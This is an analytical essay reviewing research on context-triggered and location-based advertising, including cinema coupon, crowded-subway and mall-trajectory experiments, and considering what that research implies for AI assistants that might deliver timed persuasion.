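# Advertising timed to a person's situation, and what it predicts for AI assistants that choose when to persuade

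## Background: advertising that responds to a person's situation

Pervasive advertising is advertising delivered through computing built into everyday places and devices, such as phones, screens and sensors. For example, a phone that reports its location lets an advertiser send a message when its owner is near a shop, stuck on a train or caught in the rain. Context-triggered persuasion means using data about a person's current situation to decide whether or when to send them a persuasive message. Advertisers have tried it since the 2000s. It matters again because AI assistants (conversational systems that answer, advise or act for a user) have begun to carry advertising, and some can sense what the user is doing.

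### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists developed the mechanism for triggered advertising long before there was a market for it. In 1994, Schilit, Adams and Want described software for a palm-sized wireless computer whose signals showed which room it was in, in *Context-Aware Computing Applications*. Some of the programs, which they called "context-triggered actions", used simple IF-THEN rules to run a command when a condition came true. To demonstrate this, they fixed an electronic badge to the office coffee maker, and a loudspeaker played the sound of a rooster whenever somebody made coffee. They also expected businesses to find location-dependent information a cheap way to engage large numbers of potential customers, and they saw that people would then need some assurance that the messages were genuine. In *Triggering information by context*, Brown described a similar mechanism,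 in which information attached to a particular context appears when the user enters that context. A triggered ad works the same way, but shows an offer instead of information.

Advertising became a research subject of its own within pervasive computing in 2009, with a workshop at the Pervasive 2009 conference in Nara, Japan. *Pervasive 2009 Workshop* (Quigley, 2008) reproduced the call for papers, which described the hope of "calm and interesting information" everywhere and warned of pervasive spam and surveillance. It invited both people excited by the idea and people afraid of it. At least one early reaction was hostile. *Pervasive Advertising. “A sin by any name”?* (Quigley, 2009) replied that advertising would come with sensors and public displays, just as spam had come with email and banners with the web, and that researchers had a responsibility to discuss opt-in, opt-out and regulation.

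About twenty people attended the first workshop on pervasive advertising. Schmidt (2009), in *Workshop on Pervasive Computing in Advertising*, recalled that a central question was how advertising differs from information, since much of the information that affects what people buy doesn't count as advertising. Müller, Holleis and colleagues (2009), in *Pervasive advertising*, announced a second workshop, in Lübeck that autumn, to map out research and deployment. Schmidt (2009) also reported that Daniel Michelis introduced "calm advertising", by analogy with calm computing, the idea that technology should stay at the edge of attention until somebody wants it. These were still mostly plans and ideas, and Partridge and Begole (2009), in *Activity-based advertising*, acknowledged at Nara that sensor-based systems had not yet achieved commercial success in advertising.

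In *Pervasive Advertising* (2011), the book that gathered this work, Müller, Alt and Michelis predicted that advertising would be the business model that drives pervasive computing, much as it had driven the internet. They saw six opportunities. Audiences could answer back. Campaigns could become so cheap that a market stall, or someone selling an old bicycle, could run one. Ads could become experiences for all the senses and adapt to the person and the moment. Advertisers could measure who was looking. Software could also automate persuasion, using techniques from the persuasion researcher B. J. Fogg, including making suggestions "at opportune moments".

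They feared spam, spying and subconscious manipulation. To guard against these, they wanted ads that are easy to ignore, privacy protected by law, self-regulation or both, and persuasion that is always overt. They considered it unethical to persuade people against their own interests, to target vulnerable groups such as children, or to use deception, coercion, surveillance or operant conditioning (shaping behaviour by reward and punishment).

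The book's hopes for pervasive advertising are hard to reconcile with its ethics. Müller and colleagues list among the opportunities systems that notice when many people frown and turn away at a particular part of an ad, and it is hard to see how an advertiser could learn that without surveillance. The book also offered little evidence that good timing sells. Its editors assumed that ads better adapted to the context would work better. A later chapter, *Conceptualizing Context for Pervasive Advertising* (Bauer and Spiekermann, 2011), cites sales increases of 25 to 60% at retailers such as Tesco and Spar after they installed digital displays. But the Spar study came from NEC, which makes displays, and according to the chapter, shops often showed recycled television spots in blocks of time sold in advance. Any increase in sales therefore probably had little to do with responding to the shopper's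 situation.

### How a system adapts to context

*Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) gives the standard definition of context as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. What counts as context therefore depends on the purpose. For an electronic guide to an indoor tour, Dey counts the presence of companions as context because it may affect which sites the visitor wants to see, but not the weather, because it changes nothing indoors.

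Location is the most common kind of context in advertising, and the simplest trigger is a geofence, a virtual boundary around a place that sets off an action when a device crosses it. The term was used loosely in 2009, when a paper at the Nara conference applied it to keeping Wi-Fi coverage within physical boundaries, but state laws have since defined it by distance. Washington State's *RCW 19.373.010* defines a geofence as a virtual boundary 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) or less from the perimeter of a place. New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 394-G* specifies a radius of 1,850 feet or less and includes the delivery of targeted ads to a person's device on entry in its definition. Both laws cover satellite positioning, cell towers and Wi-Fi, so switching between these technologies does not take an advertiser outside either definition.

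Bauer and Spiekermann divide the work of building a system that reacts to many facts, rather than one as a geofence does, into four phases. In the first, "conceptualizing context", designers list everything that could matter, from the shopper's mood and companions to the weather, the stock on the shelf and the retailer's own campaign. In "context computing", sensors collect readings and software combines them into a description. For example, if a cashier scans a loyalty card while an eye-tracker detects someone looking at the nearby screen, the system infers that the cardholder is looking. In "context adaptation", an algorithm turns the description into an action, and in the last phase, "responsive interfaces" present the action as text, sound or smell.

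*Context Adaptivity as Enabler for Meaningful Pervasive Advertising*, Bauer's position paper on the same research, follows one ice-cream ad from design to display. The designers decide that temperature and the number of people present are relevant. A thermometer then reads 30°C, and an eye-tracker counts two people in front of a screen. The algorithm selects ice cream and the plural form of address, and the screen shows a message asking whether they would both like a dish.

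In some of the chapter's examples, the system changes a person's situation as well as reading it. In one, a shop's system detects that a customer is in a bad mood and releases a scent of essential oil to cheer her up. The chapter does not establish how well any of this would work. Five academic experts checked its model by rearranging sticky notes and thinking aloud for 191 minutes in all. That is a reasonable test of whether the categories make sense to researchers, but it does not test whether the advertising increases sales.

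For judging results, a slightly different division is more useful. Any running system of this kind has to do four things:

1. sense something about the person or the surroundings;
2. infer the situation from it;
3. decide whether to send a message now;
4. choose the message.

Bauer and Spiekermann's "context computing" covers both sensing and inferring, and their "context adaptation" covers both deciding whether to send a message and choosing which one. Separating those two decisions matters for evidence. If a coupon does well, the moment may have been right or the discount may just have been generous, and researchers can tell which only by holding the message fixed while varying the timing. Timing is also hard to get right because, as Schilit and colleagues noted in 1994, a system that acts on every change of state triggers unwanted actions, while one that waits too long seems sluggish.

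Rules also apply at different stages. A consent requirement mainly restricts sensing. A ban on ads near clinics restricts the decision to send an ad, and may also restrict the inference about a person's situation.

### Three kinds of targeting and one umbrella

In online advertising, "contextual advertising" means matching an ad to the page on the screen, rather than to the viewer's weather or location. A February 2009 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, distinguished it from behavioural advertising. Contextual ads depend on the web page a consumer is viewing or the search they have just made, and involve little or no data storage. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, quotes the report's definition of behavioural advertising as "the tracking of a consumerʼs online activities over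 time" in order to tailor ads to that person's interests. The FTC staff thought contextual ads raised fewer privacy concerns and left them outside the report's principles. *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, CDT's commentary on the report, describes the definition of contextual advertising as still somewhat ambiguous.

An ad triggered by the present situation is different from both, and an umbrella shows how.

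Page matching chooses an ad to suit the page it appears on, such as an umbrella ad beside an article about autumn storms. The website needs to know only what the article is about, so every reader may get the same ad, including those in a dry city. Behavioural advertising depends on a stored history of what a person has done online. For example, a commuter who compared umbrellas last week might keep seeing umbrella ads on other sites, even through several days of sunshine.

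In the triggered version, rain begins as the commuter walks out of the station, two streets from a shop with umbrellas in stock. Software uses the phone's location and a weather feed to infer that the commuter is outdoors, on foot and about to get wet. It sends a message at once, since the commuter will be home in an hour, and selects one that gives the discount and directions to the shop. Müller and colleagues used nearly the same example, writing that changing posters with the weather once took a huge effort but takes little with pervasive computing.

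The inference is usually the weak point. The commuter may have an umbrella or be getting into a taxi. Under Dey's test, the rain does not even count as context for someone who will be on an underground train for the next forty minutes.

Such an ad doesn't fit neatly into the 2009 distinction. Like an ad matched to a page, it concerns only the present moment, and in principle the advertiser could discard the location reading straight away. But it requires observing a person, while page matching requires looking only at the page. A company that keeps the readings soon has a history of that person's movements and can then do behavioural advertising as well. The two methods are easy to combine (a shop might send the rain offer only to past customers), which makes it harder to tell afterwards how much the timing contributed to a sale.

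An AI assistant adds something at each of the four steps. For sensing, it has the user's own account of what they are doing and what they want, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. For inference, it can ask users what they want, which Müller and colleagues judged very difficult, perhaps impossible, to predict through observation alone. It can bring up a purchase in the middle of a relevant answer, or make unprompted contact, which is a message it sends without a question from the user. It can also write a new message for each person and respond to objections. A sponsored product, one whose seller has paid for it to appear, may then be part of what reads as advice, which makes the Nara workshop's question about advertising and information a practical one.

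### What the past record can show

The record of timed advertising can serve only as evidence by analogy about AI assistants. Quigley's argument from spam was also an analogy, and it was a sound basis for predicting whether advertising would arrive, but not whether the advertising would sell anything.

An old result carries over to a new case to the extent that its cause is also present there. If a cinema coupon sold tickets because the cinema was a short walk away, an assistant with access to the user's location should get a similar result. If the coupon sold tickets because offers by text message were still a novelty, there is no reason to expect the same again. Often a study's results fit both explanations, and the forecast then has to be less certain. The same reasoning applies to rules. A law that failed because outsiders could not observe the ads will probably fail again in private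 conversations, but if it failed because its definition mentioned only phones, a legislature can redraft it.

Three questions make the cases comparable.

The incremental effect of an advertisement is the purchases that would not have happened without it. Clicks don't measure this, and neither do raw sales, because people buy umbrellas when it rains even if they see no advertisement. To measure it, a researcher needs to compare people who receive the message with similar people in the same rain who receive nothing. To find out whether the timing changed purchases, the researcher also needs a group that receives the same message at a different moment.

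The FTC's 2009 principles were a guide to self-regulation. Staff urged companies to obtain affirmative express consent, a clear, informed act of agreement to a stated use of data, before collecting sensitive data such as health information for behavioural ads. One commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, warned that this might be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that it could regulate itself. The relevant evidence on whether consent rules changed practice is what companies went on to collect and sell and how people answered when asked, and privacy policies reveal little about either.

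Some laws forbid advertisers to use a person's presence at a sensitive location, such as a clinic or a house of worship, where being there reveals something private. It is hard to establish whether these bans have stopped the ads, because often only the recipient sees an ad. An absence of prosecutions could equally mean that advertisers are obeying the law or that nobody is checking.

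## Cinema coupons timed by distance and lead time

Cinemas sell few tickets early on a Saturday afternoon. *Mobile Targeting* (Luo, Andrews and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a cinema could fill those seats by texting half-price offers to people nearby. The experiment, on 12,265 phone users, compared sales by how far people were from the cinema and how early they got the text. Everyone was offered the same discount on the same film, so differences in sales between the groups can't be due to a better offer.

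### Two hours' notice or two days'

Andrews (2017) later described the design in *Increasing the Effectiveness of Mobile Advertising by Using Contextual Information*. The film started at 4 p.m. on a Saturday. The researchers texted people whose phones they detected in one of three zones around the cinema: up to 200 metres away, 200 to 500 metres, and 500 metres to 2 kilometres. Each person received at most one message, sent at 2 p.m. on the Thursday, Friday or Saturday, so a same-day text gave two hours' notice.

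Among people within 200 metres of the cinema, the closer to the showing a text was sent, the more tickets it sold. *The Effects of Mobile Targeting*, an earlier conference paper by Luo, Andrews and colleagues (2013), reported that at this distance a same-day text raised the odds of a purchase by 76% compared with a text sent two days ahead.

Among people in the outer zone, sales peaked at one day's notice. A text the day before raised the odds of a purchase by 71% compared with a text two days ahead, and "by 9.5 times" compared with a same-day text. The researchers had expected sales in this zone to rise steadily as the notice got longer.

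That last number, 9.5, is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of a purchase are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 200 people in 1,000 buy, the probability is 0.2, but the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. When buyers are rare, multiplying the odds by 9.5 multiplies sales by nearly as much, though total sales may still be small. When buyers are common, the same odds ratio means a much smaller multiple but far more tickets sold. The numbers in this table are invented to show the difference.

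| Invented example | Buyers per 1,000 after a same-day text | Odds | Odds × 9.5 | Buyers per 1,000 after a text the day before | Extra buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people buy | 2 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 19 | 17 |
| Many people buy | 200 | 0.25 | 2.375 | 704 | 504 |

In the first row, 981 people in 1,000 still ignore the better-timed message. (An increase "by 9.5 times" literally means multiplying by 10.5, which would add about two buyers to that row.) The second row is certainly too high for the cinema, since Andrews charts the estimated responses on a scale that ends at 0.20. Ratios based on small counts are also unstable. If four people instead of two had bought after the same-day text in the first row, the ratio would drop to about 4.8. So the 9.5 is good evidence that two hours' notice worked badly for distant people, but poor evidence of how many seats the cinema could fill by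 texting them earlier.

These comparisons are all between people who received a text. They help a cinema decide when to send an offer it already plans to send, but measuring the offer's incremental effect would require a comparison with people who received nothing.

Distance is also hard to interpret because it was measured from wherever the person's phone was when the text went out. Somebody within 200 metres of a cinema at 2 p.m. on a Saturday may well be out shopping with a free afternoon, while somebody in the same spot at 2 p.m. on a Thursday may work next door and spend Saturday on the other side of the city. Some of the advantage of short notice may therefore come from reaching people who are already out on a Saturday. Luo and colleagues report that their results survived randomisation checks, alternative statistical models and an analysis of people's phone use, but it is hard to see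 how phone use could show who had a free weekend.

### Why notice might matter

The researchers explain their results with construal-level theory, which holds that people think concretely about things that are near in time or space and abstractly about things that are distant. A film around the corner in two hours might bring to mind the seats and the walk over, while a film across town on Saturday might bring to mind only the general idea of seeing a film. In this explanation, concrete thoughts make people feel more involved in the offer, and feeling involved makes them keener to buy. In follow-up surveys, people who received messages close in time and place thought about the offer more concretely, felt more involved and had a stronger intention to buy, which fits this explanation.

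The surveys are weak support for this theory, because they measured intentions rather than the sales measured in the experiment, and a survey after the fact can't establish what ticket buyers were thinking. The theory also fits only part of the result. If closeness in time makes an offer more vivid, a same-day text should have helped distant people too, but for them it did far worse than a text the day before. To explain that, the researchers need a second cause, that people farther away need time to plan and travel. Travel can't account for much of the gap, because 2 kilometres is about 25 minutes on foot and the recipients had two hours. It seems more likely that many of them already had plans for the afternoon. Chance may also have exaggerated the gap, if only a few people bought after the same-day text.

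A large replication project has since cast doubt on construal level theory. Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, invited laboratories to take part, citing signs of publication bias and a median sample of only 48 people in earlier studies. The results, from 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions, were published in April 2026 in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, by Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues. They found that distance in time made thinking more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. For distance in space, the effect was 0.04, compared with 0.55, and its confidence interval included zero. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the samples contained many inattentive participants and that other recent, well-powered studies support it.

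None of those tests involved advertising, so they don't invalidate the cinema's sales figures. But they weaken the reason to expect the same pattern for other products.

Planning could explain the results without such a theory. In *Mobile Promotions*, a review of phone coupons, Andrews, Goehring and colleagues (2016) suggest that a short period to use a coupon puts off people who have to travel, while a long one puts off people close by. They also cite the suggestion that a short period increases sales by making the offer urgent. In the cinema experiment, the coupon was for one showing, so a later text was always more urgent too, and the two hours may have worked on nearby people as a deadline.

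### Discounts for people who would have paid anyway

A coupon can increase ticket sales and still reduce revenue. In an invented example, ten people near a cinema already intend to pay 60 for a ticket, and a half-price coupon attracts six more. Sales rise from 10 to 16, but revenue falls from 600 to 480 because the first ten people also use the coupon. Economists call those ten sales inframarginal. Sending coupons to people when they are near a shop makes the problem worse, because many of them are already on their way in.

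Fong, Fang and Luo (2015), in *Geo-Conquesting*, tested sending coupons to people near a competitor. They ran a randomised experiment at three similar shopping areas, one at the advertiser's own location, one at its competitor's, and one used as a benchmark. Near the advertiser's own location, each further price cut brought in less than the one before. Luo (2015), in *An Unprecedented Era of Mobile Marketing*, explains that customers there would have bought without the coupon. Near the competitor, the returns to deeper discounts increased. A small discount rarely drew people away from the more convenient location, but those who did come were customers the advertiser would otherwise have missed.

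Andrews and colleagues describe a Guatemalan discount app called "Hijack", which detected shoppers approaching a shoe store's competitors and offered them 99% off at the shoe store. The discount shrank by one percentage point for every second they took to get there.

Targeting people near a competitor is also partly a matter of timing, because people there may be about to buy. Fong and colleagues describe "heightened demand" at such locations. But their experiment compared places and prices, so it can't separate the value of reaching people at that moment from the value of reaching different people. They also tested promotions by one firm while its competitor did nothing, and they describe the work as only a first step towards understanding competition.

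### When both cinemas send coupons

The same three researchers then worked with Jean-Pierre Dubé, an economist at the University of Chicago, on *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons* (Dubé, Fang and colleagues, 2016). They persuaded a phone company in a large Asian city to let them vary the prices of two rival cinemas at once. The cinemas were in shopping malls 4 kilometres apart. Between 11 a.m. and noon on a Saturday, the company detected about 57,000 subscribers within 500 metres of either mall, and the researchers sampled 18,000 of them.

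They randomly divided these people into nine groups of about 2,000. One group received nothing. The others received an offer from the cinema in the mall where they were (20% or 40% off), an offer from the cinema in the other mall (40% or 60% off), or both. Each offer was for a voucher for any 2D film that day, and the normal price was 75 RMB (Chinese yuan).

The researchers could estimate the incremental effect of the messages by comparing recipients with the group that received no message. For eleven days, the phone company tracked the phones of people in this group and counted anyone who stayed in either cinema for at least 90 minutes as having bought a ticket. The researchers chose a long period because a coupon valid for one day may only bring forward a visit that someone would have made the following week. This method raises a privacy concern because it involved tracking people who never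 received a message.

Of the people who received no coupon, 0.5% went to the nearby cinema. Among those who received one, 2.25% bought tickets with a 20% discount and 5.2% with a 40% discount. The 40% discount added about 4.7 buyers per 100 people. Even if everybody who would have gone anyway used the coupon, they would make up only about a tenth of its buyers, so few discounts went to people who would have paid full price. This is probably largely because the coupons were for a slow hour. Before a popular evening film, many more people would already be planning to pay full price. Although the 40% discount multiplied the odds of a purchase by nearly 11, about 95% of recipients still bought nothing.

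The coupon also raised revenue by more than it cost to send. At these rates, the nearby cinema took in about 0.38 RMB per person without a message and 2.34 RMB with the 40% discount, while an advertiser normally paid the phone company 0.08 RMB per text.

The more distant cinema, 4 kilometres away, needed a much deeper discount to attract people. When the nearby cinema sent no offer, 40% off drew 0.35% of recipients to the distant cinema, and 60% off drew 2.8%. This fits the increasing returns that Fong and colleagues found. But the rate for the 60% discount fell to 1.1% when the nearby cinema offered 20% off, and to 0.65% when it offered 40% off. The distant cinema's offers had little or no effect on the nearby cinema's sales. When the nearby cinema offered 40% off, 5.2% of people bought from it if the distant cinema sent nothing and 4.75% if the distant cinema offered 60% off, a difference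 that chance could explain. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #62* gives slightly lower rates for the distant cinema's 60% discount (2.37%, 0.94% and 0.6%), with the same pattern.

A cinema that tested its coupons while its rival sent none would therefore expect too much from them. To estimate how much, Dubé and colleagues needed to know where prices would settle if both cinemas kept adjusting them. Both would have earned more at prices lower than any tested in the experiment, so they fitted a statistical model of demand to the results and used it to predict sales at those prices. They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of prices at which neither cinema could earn more by changing only its own price. When each cinema had to charge everybody the same price, the equilibrium price was about 19 RMB at both.

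They compared this with two kinds of targeting. Under location targeting, a cinema charges different prices in the two malls. Under behavioural targeting, it charges different prices to people who have visited the cinema in the past two months and people who haven't. The phone company inferred who had visited from its location records. The table gives each cinema's estimated gain in revenue over charging everyone the same price.

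| Kind of targeting | Cinema | Gain if only this cinema targets | Gain if both target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A | 1.18% | 0.14% |
| Location | B | 3.82% | 2.44% |
| Past visits | A | 0.45% | 0.95% |
| Past visits | B | 0.94% | 1.18% |

The gains from location shrink because each cinema sets its lowest price where the other hoped to earn most. Each has an advantage in its own mall and wants to keep prices up there, but needs a deep discount to attract anybody from the other mall. In the model, cinema A charges about 20 RMB in its own mall and 10 in B's, and B does much the same in reverse. Past visits have the opposite effect. Both cinemas expect recent filmgoers to pay more, so both raise their prices for them, to about 23 or 24 RMB, and neither undercuts the other by much.

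Chicago Booth's press release *Competing for customers at the cinema* warned of a "war of attrition" in which both companies lose money. In the model's estimates, however, both cinemas still gained slightly on average from location targeting, although cinema A had an almost 50% chance of earning less than it would with a single price. In the version published in 2017, Dubé and colleagues conclude that both cinemas would choose to target by past visits alone rather than combine them with location.

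These equilibrium figures are much less certain than the sales figures. In the model, between 19% and 28% of the people in a mall buy from their own cinema at about 19 RMB, but in the experiment no group bought at a rate above 7%, and the lowest price anybody saw from their own cinema was 45 RMB. The results also depend on the form of the model. In a simpler logit model that the researchers tried, which fitted the data less well, location targeting left both cinemas worse off than a single price. *Competitive Mobile Geo Targeting* (Chen, Li and Sun, 2017) shows in theory that targeting can produce higher profits than a single price. In its model, customers can travel to wherever the offer is best, so firms limit their price cuts because cutting too far in one place takes sales from themselves in another.

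The direction of the competitive effect is better established than its size because it was observed directly in the experiment, where the distant cinema's coupon sold less than half as well once the nearby cinema sent even a modest one.

Location also mattered much less than price. In the model, cinema B earned 2.91 RMB per person when it charged everyone the same low price, and 3.02 RMB when it targeted customers by location and its rival did not respond. Most of the money came from no longer charging 75 RMB at an hour when demand was low.

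### Purchases that come later

All three experiments focus on purchases made soon after a message, which may overstate or understate its effect. A discount may bring forward a visit that would have happened anyway, so that same-day sales exaggerate the effect. Someone who ignores the coupon may still learn from it that there is a cinema nearby and go a week later, which same-day sales would miss.

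In *Contemporaneous and Delayed Sales Impact of Location-Based Mobile Promotions*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2015) distinguished immediate sales from delayed ones. In related time-series models of cinema ticket sales, location-based promotions raised sales on the same day, on the next day, and cumulatively over the nine days after the promotion. The later sales made up 66% of the total effect. If that is right, a cinema that counted only same-day purchases would miss about two thirds of the effect.

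A time-series model has to infer from changes in sales what would have happened without the promotion, but sales also change with new releases and holidays. The promotions may also overlap with other advertising. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Effective Is Location-Targeted Mobile Advertising?* describes a year of data on more than 3.2 million customers of an Asian phone company that texted people near participating cinemas. The same company sent other film ads to people who had recently bought tickets and showed pop-up ads to people who logged on to its website. Any of these could have contributed to a ticket bought five days after a text. The experiment by Dubé and colleagues avoids this problem by having a control group, but it used its eleven days of tracking to count visits by people who had received nothing, and its sales figures for the coupons cover vouchers for the day of the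 message.

Delayed purchases also weaken the case for precise timing. If two thirds of the message's effect appears on later days, much of its effect comes from making people aware of the cinema, and the exact hour should matter less for that.

### How much of this was timing

Of these experiments, only Luo and colleagues' varied the timing of a message while keeping the offer fixed. Fong and colleagues varied place and price. Dubé and colleagues sampled everyone within a single hour, so their results can't show whether another hour or day would have been better.

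For people near the cinema, sending the text two hours ahead instead of two days ahead multiplied the odds of a purchase by 1.76. In the experiment by Dubé and colleagues, raising the nearby cinema's discount from 20% to 40% multiplied the odds by about 2.4. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments that used different offers, but it suggests that good timing was worth somewhat less than another 20 percentage points off the price. That would still be valuable to a cinema, since changing when a text is sent costs nothing, unlike a discount.

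The best moment also depended on distance. Sending every offer as late as possible would have worked well within 200 metres of the cinema and badly in the outer zone. Different people are near a cinema on a Thursday than on a Saturday, so even the 1.76 figure may partly reflect who was there. To remove that effect, researchers would have to choose the people first and then randomly assign the day each person hears about the film. They would also need more than one film, because a single Saturday showing may have had an unusual audience.

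The lesson for AI assistants depends on why two hours' notice failed for people farther away. If a handful of missing sales inflated the ratio, there is little to learn from it. If those people already had plans, the phone company was using location as a poor substitute for knowing who was free, and an assistant that can read its user's calendar would have that information directly.

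## Ads on crowded trains and offers that follow shoppers through a mall

Two people in the same place can be in different situations. On a rush-hour train, one passenger has a seat and another is squashed against the door. In a mall, one shopper is hurrying to replace a broken kettle while another is killing time. A phone company that knew only their locations would treat both passengers the same way, and both shoppers the same way. Some of the researchers who ran the cinema experiments also asked whether advertisers could do better by using a person's situation as well as their location.

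### Text messages on a packed train

In *Mobile Ad Effectiveness* (2016), Andrews, Luo and colleagues studied 14,972 phone users on the subway of a large Asian city. A telecom provider sent offers to randomly chosen passengers and recorded who bought. The offers were for digital services such as video streaming, according to *In a maddening subway crowd?* (2016), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study. Passengers could presumably buy these services without leaving the train.

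The researchers estimated crowding from the number of active phones on each train. Because some passengers use other providers, the usual method is to divide the phone count by the provider's market share. For example, if a provider with 70% of the market detects 140 phones, the estimate is 200 passengers, or four per square metre on a train with 50 square metres of floor.

The share of recipients who bought rose from 2.1% on trains with fewer than two people per square metre to 4.3% on trains with five. Even on the fullest trains, 957 of every 1,000 recipients did not buy.

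Andrews later reported much smaller increases. Compared with trains carrying 1.96 passengers per square metre, a purchase was 16.0% more likely at 4.02 passengers and 46.9% more likely at 4.97. The 2016 figures, 2.1% and 4.3%, amount to an increase of about 105%. The starting point explains some of the difference, because "fewer than two" includes nearly empty trains, and Andrews's chart starts at 0.91 passengers per square metre. It can't explain all of it, because the chart's scale runs only from 2.5% to 4.1%. A rise across the whole scale would be only 64%, and neither 2016 figure would fit on it. The two sets of figures probably come from different statistical adjustments or different groups of passengers (Andrews mentions "over 10,000 commuters"). An increase of about half, from two passengers per square metre to five, seems the safer estimate.

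Most of that increase came on very crowded trains. Going from two to four passengers per square metre added 16%, and going from four to five added another 27%. An advertiser would gain little from targeting moderately busy trains.

### Passengers who didn't choose the crowd

The provider could choose recipients at random, but it couldn't assign them to full or empty trains. People who travel at eight in the morning are more likely to have jobs, and perhaps have more money to spend on video. Andrews and colleagues adjusted for peak hours, weekends and people's phone habits, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

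They therefore looked at changes in crowding that passengers couldn't have planned for. When a train is delayed, people build up on the platform and the next train is fuller than usual, though most of its passengers would have been travelling anyway. When a street closes, people who would have gone by car or bus take the subway. The link between crowding and purchases held in both cases.

Neither train delays nor street closures completely isolate the effect of crowding. A delay also makes people late and gives them longer to look at their phones. AdExchanger's *NYU Professor Outlines Why People On Crowded Subway Cars Respond Well*, an article about a book by Anindya Ghose, one of the researchers, reports that response rates rise further during a delay or disruption, which suggests delays may have an effect of their own. A street closure doesn't make the train late, but it brings in different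 passengers, who may be more annoyed than the regulars. Because the two cases have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that their results are in the same direction. I would be more confident if the same passengers had received offers on both crowded and uncrowded days.

As in the first cinema experiment, everyone counted in these figures received an offer, so the figures don't measure how much the offer increased sign-ups. People stuck in a crowd may sign up for more video without an offer.

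### Relief from the crowd, or taking advantage of it

Andrews and colleagues call their explanation "mobile immersion". As strangers press in, passengers lose their personal space and turn to their phones to get some of it back. Ghose, Andrews and colleagues add in *Commuters in Crowded Subway Trains Are More Likely to Respond* that phones also help people avoid eye contact. Once passengers are absorbed in their phones, they are more likely to notice a text and act on it. The evidence comes from follow-up surveys of buyers and non-buyers, which the provider ran through its call centre, according to SERVSIG, a network of services researchers. People are not very good at explaining afterwards why they bought something, so these surveys can make the explanation plausible but can't establish it.

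A later study in the Chinese city of Qingdao supports part of it. *Securing Personal Space in the Crowd* used phone records from more than 200,000 subway commuters to examine their phone use when no promotion prompted it. People used their phones more on crowded trains, especially for social apps.

The online appendix to *Securing Personal Space in the Crowd* reports that passengers spent slightly more time shopping on their phones as trains filled up, but the increase was much smaller than for social apps, and shopping's share of phone time fell slightly. The researchers also predicted each train's crowding from the previous day's crowding and from crowding on another line, to remove the influence of anything particular to that trip. Social use still rose with this predicted crowding, but time spent shopping did not.

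They then asked 315 people to imagine themselves in a subway carriage, randomly varying how crowded it was. The crowded carriage made people feel more stressed and more strongly that others were invading their space, and those who felt invaded were keener to use their phones. But crowding had almost no effect on "mobile immersion", which the researchers measured with two questions, adapted from Andrews and colleagues, about wanting to get away by oneself and to spend the ride quietly. Wanting those things is not quite the same as being absorbed in a phone. The broad idea that people retreat to their phones still holds, but it looks doubtful that a crowd puts them in the mood to shop. The ads may have worked mainly because more people were looking at their screens.

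Stress is another possible cause. In *Seizing the Commuting Moment*, a telecom provider sent 14,741 coupons to 9,928 users of public transport apps, and commuters were about three times as likely to redeem one as other users. The researchers attribute this to the stress of commuting and recommend sending offers at rush hour, when stress is high. Commuters also responded better to coupons that expired soon, while other users preferred longer ones. But it is hard to separate stress from crowding or commuters' habits in this comparison, because rush hour is both stressful and crowded, and commuters and non-commuters are different people. In the Qingdao survey, though, people who felt more stressed were less inclined to use their phones, once the researchers allowed for the other feelings they measured.

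Whether any of this is good for the passenger depends on which explanation is right. Andrews and colleagues suggest that ads can be "a welcome relief" on a crowded train. If someone stuck against a door for forty minutes buys a film and enjoys it, that seems a fair description. *Seizing the Commuting Moment*, on the other hand, recommends "carefully exploiting commuting". If discomfort makes people buy things they would turn down an hour later, the advertiser is profiting from a bad moment. (Whether the law would treat that as exploitation is a separate matter.)

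A purchase rate of 4.3% fits both accounts, but data on use and cancellations after purchase would help to tell them apart. If the ads were a relief, people who bought on crowded trains should use the service as much as people who bought on quiet ones, and cancel no more often. If the ads took advantage of the crowded-train buyers, those buyers should cancel more often and leave more subscriptions unused.

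A provider could also randomly send some passengers a good deal and others a poor one. If crowding raised sales of the good deal much more than sales of the poor one, passengers would still be judging what they bought. If it raised both equally, they might be paying less attention to the price. It would be cheaper to ask passengers on a calm day whether they would like offers on crowded trains, and their answers would help check the claim that such offers are welcome.

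The reason crowding works also matters for AI assistants. If crowding works by getting people to look at their phones, it should have little effect on a passenger who is already talking to an assistant. If it works through discomfort, an assistant may be better able than a phone company to use it, because passengers may tell the assistant that they are having a terrible journey.

### Choosing an offer from a shopper's path

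Ghose, Li and Liu, in *Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns*, tried to learn about people's situations from how they moved. For 14 days in June 2014, they tracked shoppers in a large Asian mall with 252 stores. To use the free Wi-Fi, shoppers had to give their age, gender, income range and type of credit card. The network could then locate their phones to within about 2 metres.

The software compared shoppers in four ways: when they came and left, where they walked, which stores they visited and for how long, and how fast they moved. It gave less weight to popular spots, since two people alone in a corridor probably have more in common than two people in a packed concourse. It then sorted shoppers into ten groups with similar movements and sent each person an offer from a store they had not visited but similar shoppers often had. Most of the groups did not differ significantly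 in age, income or gender, so the paths gave advertisers information that those traits alone did not.

The researchers randomly assigned shoppers to receive no offer, an offer from a random store, an offer based on their current location, or one based on their path. They collected 83,370 responses. A path-based system might do well simply by recommending popular stores, so they also resampled the groups to give each the same mix of stores. The table shows the results after that adjustment.

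| Offer | Redeemed | Spent at the advertised store | Spent in the whole mall | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $84.98 | 2.6 |
| Random store | 14% | $22.21 | $82.26 | 2.3 |
| Based on location | 21% | $40.03 | $170.12 | 3.4 |
| Based on path | 31% | $56.78 | $193.06 | 4.3 |

Shoppers also took less than a third as long to redeem the path-based offers as the random ones. The ranking was the same among the 25 best-selling stores, with redemption rates of 17%, 25% and 37%.

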